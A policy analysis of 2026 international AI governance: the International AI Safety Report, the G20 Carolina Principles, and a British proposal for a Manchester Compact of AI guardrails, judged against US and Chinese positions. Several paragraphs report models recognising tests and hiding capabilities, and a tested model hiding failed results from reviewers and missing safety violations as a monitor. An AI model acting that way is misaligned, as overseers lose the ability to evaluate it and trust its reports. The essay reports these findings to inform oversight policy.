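The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim edition in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The United States and China both had nominees on the panel for the interim and first full editions. The January 2025 edition came out nine days after Trump took office, so the American contribution to it was the Biden administration's.

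The Trump administration declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed this to *Time* and said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Roughly 30 countries and international organisations did back it, including China. China was therefore supporting a British project a year after Britain sided with the United States in Paris. If Chinese officials had wanted to punish Britain for that alignment, they could easily have withdrawn from the report.

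The American refusal may have had little to do with Britain, since the administration was pulling out of many kinds of international bodies. But it signed the New Delhi declaration later the same month, so it did not object to every joint text on AI. It may have objected to the report's findings. According to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore*, the second edition found that existing safety mechanisms already fell short, partly because models can recognise a test and hide their capabilities. The White House preferred to talk about AI's opportunities, so it could more easily sign a declaration that praised trustworthy systems in general terms.

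The report also lets officials see whether companies keep their promises. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a shorter paper issued that November, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks for testing and managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Sixteen companies had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit eighteen months before, so several were probably late.

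China has taken part in the report for longer than in anything else that began at Bletchley. That is a success for Britain on the third of the four tests, though there is no sign that the report has changed either government's policy.

### What the G20 agreed in North Carolina

The United States used its G20 presidency to argue against new institutions for governing AI. Before a two-day meeting of ministers opened in North Carolina on 1 September 2026, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create any, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The request went beyond a preference for light rules, because it would also have ruled out institutions that might write stricter ones later. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety.

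By the next day all the members had backed the American-led Carolina Principles. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) lists China and Britain among the governments represented. According to TechRepublic, the principles favour innovation, existing regulators for each industry, and rules aimed at demonstrated harms rather than expected ones. Howard Lutnick called the consensus "no small feat". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, was less enthusiastic. She pointed to the weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed and said it was hard for so many countries to agree.

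TechRepublic thought China had signed for tactical reasons, because Chinese and American companies both benefit when other governments impose few limits. That is plausible, but China does not object to new bodies in general. On 16 July, according to the Washington Examiner, it hosted the signing of an agreement by 29 countries to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in China. Chinese officials backed the principles less than seven weeks later, presumably reading them as advice about domestic regulators that would leave governments free to set up international organisations.

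On that reading, the principles leave Burnham considerable freedom. They are not binding, and the Manchester Compact as he has described it does not require a new regulator. AISI, CAISI and the companies' own safety teams already exist. Incident reporting should also be acceptable to a government that wants rules about demonstrated harm, since incidents are demonstrated harms.

The preference for demonstrated harm is a bigger obstacle to what Burnham wants most. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the ministers not to regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm". Burnham's main fear is that AI will improve itself without human direction, which has not happened yet. He therefore has to ask G20 governments to act on a forecast, a year after they, including Britain, agreed to be wary of doing so. As The Next Web pointed out, G20 language is not binding but becomes a reference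 point for national governments. American negotiators can therefore cite the Carolina text against the British position.

### What Burnham proposed on 30 November

Burnham announced his plan to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the House of Commons' other committees. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" because AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. When AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement, specialists call it "recursive self-improvement". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, is more cautious about how close this is. AI agents already write code, run experiments and test some of their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results, and progress could slow down or speed up.

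A few days earlier, a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had given the subject some urgency. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

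The prime minister based his warning on a four-page letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

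As evidence, they noted that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. In 85% of runs it suspected it was being examined. These results are troubling for any plan to use AI to supervise AI.

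The letter gives Burnham a technical case from his own officials, which few other leaders have. It may also cause him trouble in Washington. AISI could measure GPT-6.2 Astra this way because an American company gave it access, which the White House had delayed two months earlier. American officials could reasonably ask why they should help a British institute gather evidence for international rules that their president opposes.

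In return, Britain offered to have AISI evaluate companies' models independently and to open the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The office's statement does not exclude China, though AISI's intelligence links would make close work with Chinese laboratories difficult. The latest Budget had set aside another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI should be able to afford some of this work.

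AISI was also due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December. It does not seem to have done so by 4 December, when Enikos, summarising Politico, still described agreement on technical standards for advanced AI as Britain's first task in the G20. The standards will matter more than the speech, because governments cannot say much about a guardrail until they know what it would require of them.

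### How the guardrails fit American and Chinese positions

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have responded publicly to the Compact in its first few days, so their earlier statements are the best guide. The American statements are hard to reconcile. About a week after agreeing with Xi to a dialogue on AI risks, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Scott Bessent was nevertheless planning the substance of the dialogue in November.

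**Human control.** Burnham's first guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Xi came closest to endorsing this during his visit to Washington. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought Trump differed even from Xi in wanting to leave AI as it was. Bessent's language about keeping human judgement in command is more promising.

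The wording could still cause disagreement. Burnham said that "elected governments" must shape AI's future, a phrase China could not accept in a treaty or a communiqué. And if AISI's directors are right that no method reliably makes a model do what its developers intend, nobody can guarantee the guardrail. China and the United States could probably both sign it as an aim, but neither has said it would accept it as a ban on companies building systems they cannot control.

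Under a joint agreement, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. The United States and China have moved furthest on this point. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept, but by the end of that week the two governments had agreed to create a channel. G7 leaders had also discussed incident sharing in June, when France brought India, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt into the talks, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026).

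The Compact calls for more than a channel between two governments, which does not inform the public or place requirements on developers. Britain's own record is also incomplete. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have promised only to review whether government services should come under the same rules.

Independent checks are probably the hardest of the four for both powers. The American government examines frontier models but wants to control who else sees them and when. CAISI, the obvious American partner for any system of checks, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its technical work may be excellent, but foreign governments would have trouble treating its results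 as independent.

China has given no sign that it would let foreign experts examine its companies' unreleased models. It took no part in the Bletchley testing plan and did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. The most likely compromise is for each country to check its own developers using methods they have all agreed on. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects could be a start, but Burnham would have to accept checks that outsiders could not verify.

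The last guardrail, **AI for good**, is that AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Both sides would welcome the first half, since American officials want growth and China wants developing countries to benefit. The second half raises the question of open-weight models, because a company that has released a model's weights cannot stop a criminal from using them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Chinese officials could read a promise to keep AI from bad actors as a demand to stop releasing open models. The United States might use the same words to justify withholding models from foreigners, as it did in June.

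The table suggests wording that both governments could probably accept, next to versions that would ask something difficult of at least one of them.

| Guardrail | Both could probably accept | Harder to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans should remain in control of AI | Developers halt automated research they cannot supervise |
| Openness | Governments warn each other of serious incidents | Developers publish incident reports by a fixed deadline |
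| Independent checks | Countries share methods of testing | Outside experts examine frontier models before release |
| AI for good | Wider use in science and medicine | Limits on releasing the weights of dangerous models |

A Compact made up of the easier versions would resemble the Bletchley Declaration. The warnings about incidents would be the main advance on it.

### The companies and Burnham's own government

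Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the announcement, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked both men how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Downing Street did not publish their answers. It asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on the new standards, but AISI cannot make them do either.

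Some companies have shown that they want governments involved, though not necessarily under British leadership. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. In October, Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six large American technology companies. Burnham could try to build on that accord, since the companies may find it easier to repeat promises they have already made. But companies that have satisfied the White House have less reason to take on extra duties at Britain's request.

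The British government has not settled its own position. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), the government has since decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, even though MPs want stronger oversight at home.

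There are reasons to seek an international agreement before passing a British law. A law written first might not match what other governments later agree, and American officials could portray it as a burden on their companies. But this order leaves Burnham asking other countries to accept independent checks that British law does not require, which Chinese or American negotiators are sure to notice.

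Politico's analysis, as Enikos summarised it, also raised doubts about Burnham's command of the subject. He admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and said it was "unthinkable" how much more important the issue had become in his four months in office. Some of his more technically minded colleagues scorned that remark in their WhatsApp groups. A leader who comes late to a subject can still negotiate well, and officials do most of the work before a summit. Their task will be harder if ministers keep disagreeing about what Britain wants.

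### All of the G20, or those willing to join

The G20 has some advantages for talks between rivals. Turobov (2025) of Cambridge University's Bennett School studied 71 official G20 documents from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. American and Chinese officials are therefore used to discussing AI there in cooperative terms. But diplomats can easily keep rivalry out of a text by omitting whatever the rivals disagree about, and Turobov found that the documents largely ignored wider questions of economic power.

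A G20 member that stays away from a summit may lose its power to block consensus. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how the leaders who met in Johannesburg in November 2025, during the American boycott, adopted a declaration that treated AI mainly as a means of development. If Trump stayed away from Manchester, Burnham could in principle secure a G20 declaration there too, but it would not be an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

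Britain could stop looking for unanimity and gather the states willing to go further, starting with the middle powers that Chatham House wants it to bring together. Such a group could agree on a deadline for reporting AI incidents or on independent testing without waiting for the United States. If enough large markets joined, AI companies might follow the group's standards everywhere to avoid running separate systems.

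Such a group risks becoming one more camp. Chan and Alden of the London School of Economics warn of "fragmentation", in which competing systems led by the G7 and by China split technical standards and disrupt supply chains. China's new organisation already has 29 signatories. Beijing would see a British coalition made up mostly of American allies as part of the other system, whatever Burnham called it. Chan and Alden also warn of "hollowness" in new arrangements for governing AI. That risk would be greater for a text that all the G20 members could sign.

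To convene across blocs, Britain would need both the United States and China to join. If both signed a text that Russia or India refused, Britain would still have done what Burnham promised. Unanimity alone would not be enough, since the Carolina Principles were unanimous but Britain did not write them. An agreement with China but not the United States would repeat the Paris summit, while one with the United States but not China would resemble the Bletchley testing plan or Pax Silica.

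The text would also have to require something new of at least one side. Extending the American and Chinese incident warnings to other governments would do that. Britain could put this promise in a short statement for the whole G20 and leave stricter testing rules to an annex that countries could join when they were ready. The annex would probably start with friendly governments, as the testing plan did, but unlike in 2023, Britain could invite China to join from the beginning.

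### The comparison with Gordon Brown

Enikos reports that Burnham hopes to use Brown's G20 presidency as his model. The precedent is encouraging on its face. Britain chose the agenda for the London summit in April 2009, where leaders including Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed on $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks in the financial system.

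But Brown's circumstances were very different. Banks had already failed and trade was collapsing, so nobody could call the harm hypothetical. The United States wanted a deal as much as Britain did, and had hosted the G20 leaders' first crisis meeting five months earlier. Britain was also a leading power in banking, because so much of the world's business went through London, but it has no comparable weight in frontier AI. Brown could also offer China two things it valued, a seat on the new board and the promise of a larger voice in the International Monetary Fund.

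Even at Britain's most successful summit, the British host did not settle every dispute. France wanted the summit to endorse a published list of tax havens, and China objected because it feared for Hong Kong and Macau. At this point, the most difficult of the summit, Obama took Hu and Nicolas Sarkozy aside and found wording that both could accept. Trump is much less likely to do that for Burnham.

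Brown's summit created the Financial Stability Board. Shortly before the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to The Next Web. Burnham could cite the board as proof that a G20 institution can be useful to every member, including the United States. But Washington has asked the G20 not to create a new body of this kind for AI.

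Burnham has more time than Brown had. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates of the leaders' meeting as 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after Burnham proposed the Compact. But if the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone keep doubling in length every five months, they will be about five times as long by then. Standards that AISI drafts for Miami would then need revising before anyone signed them in Manchester.
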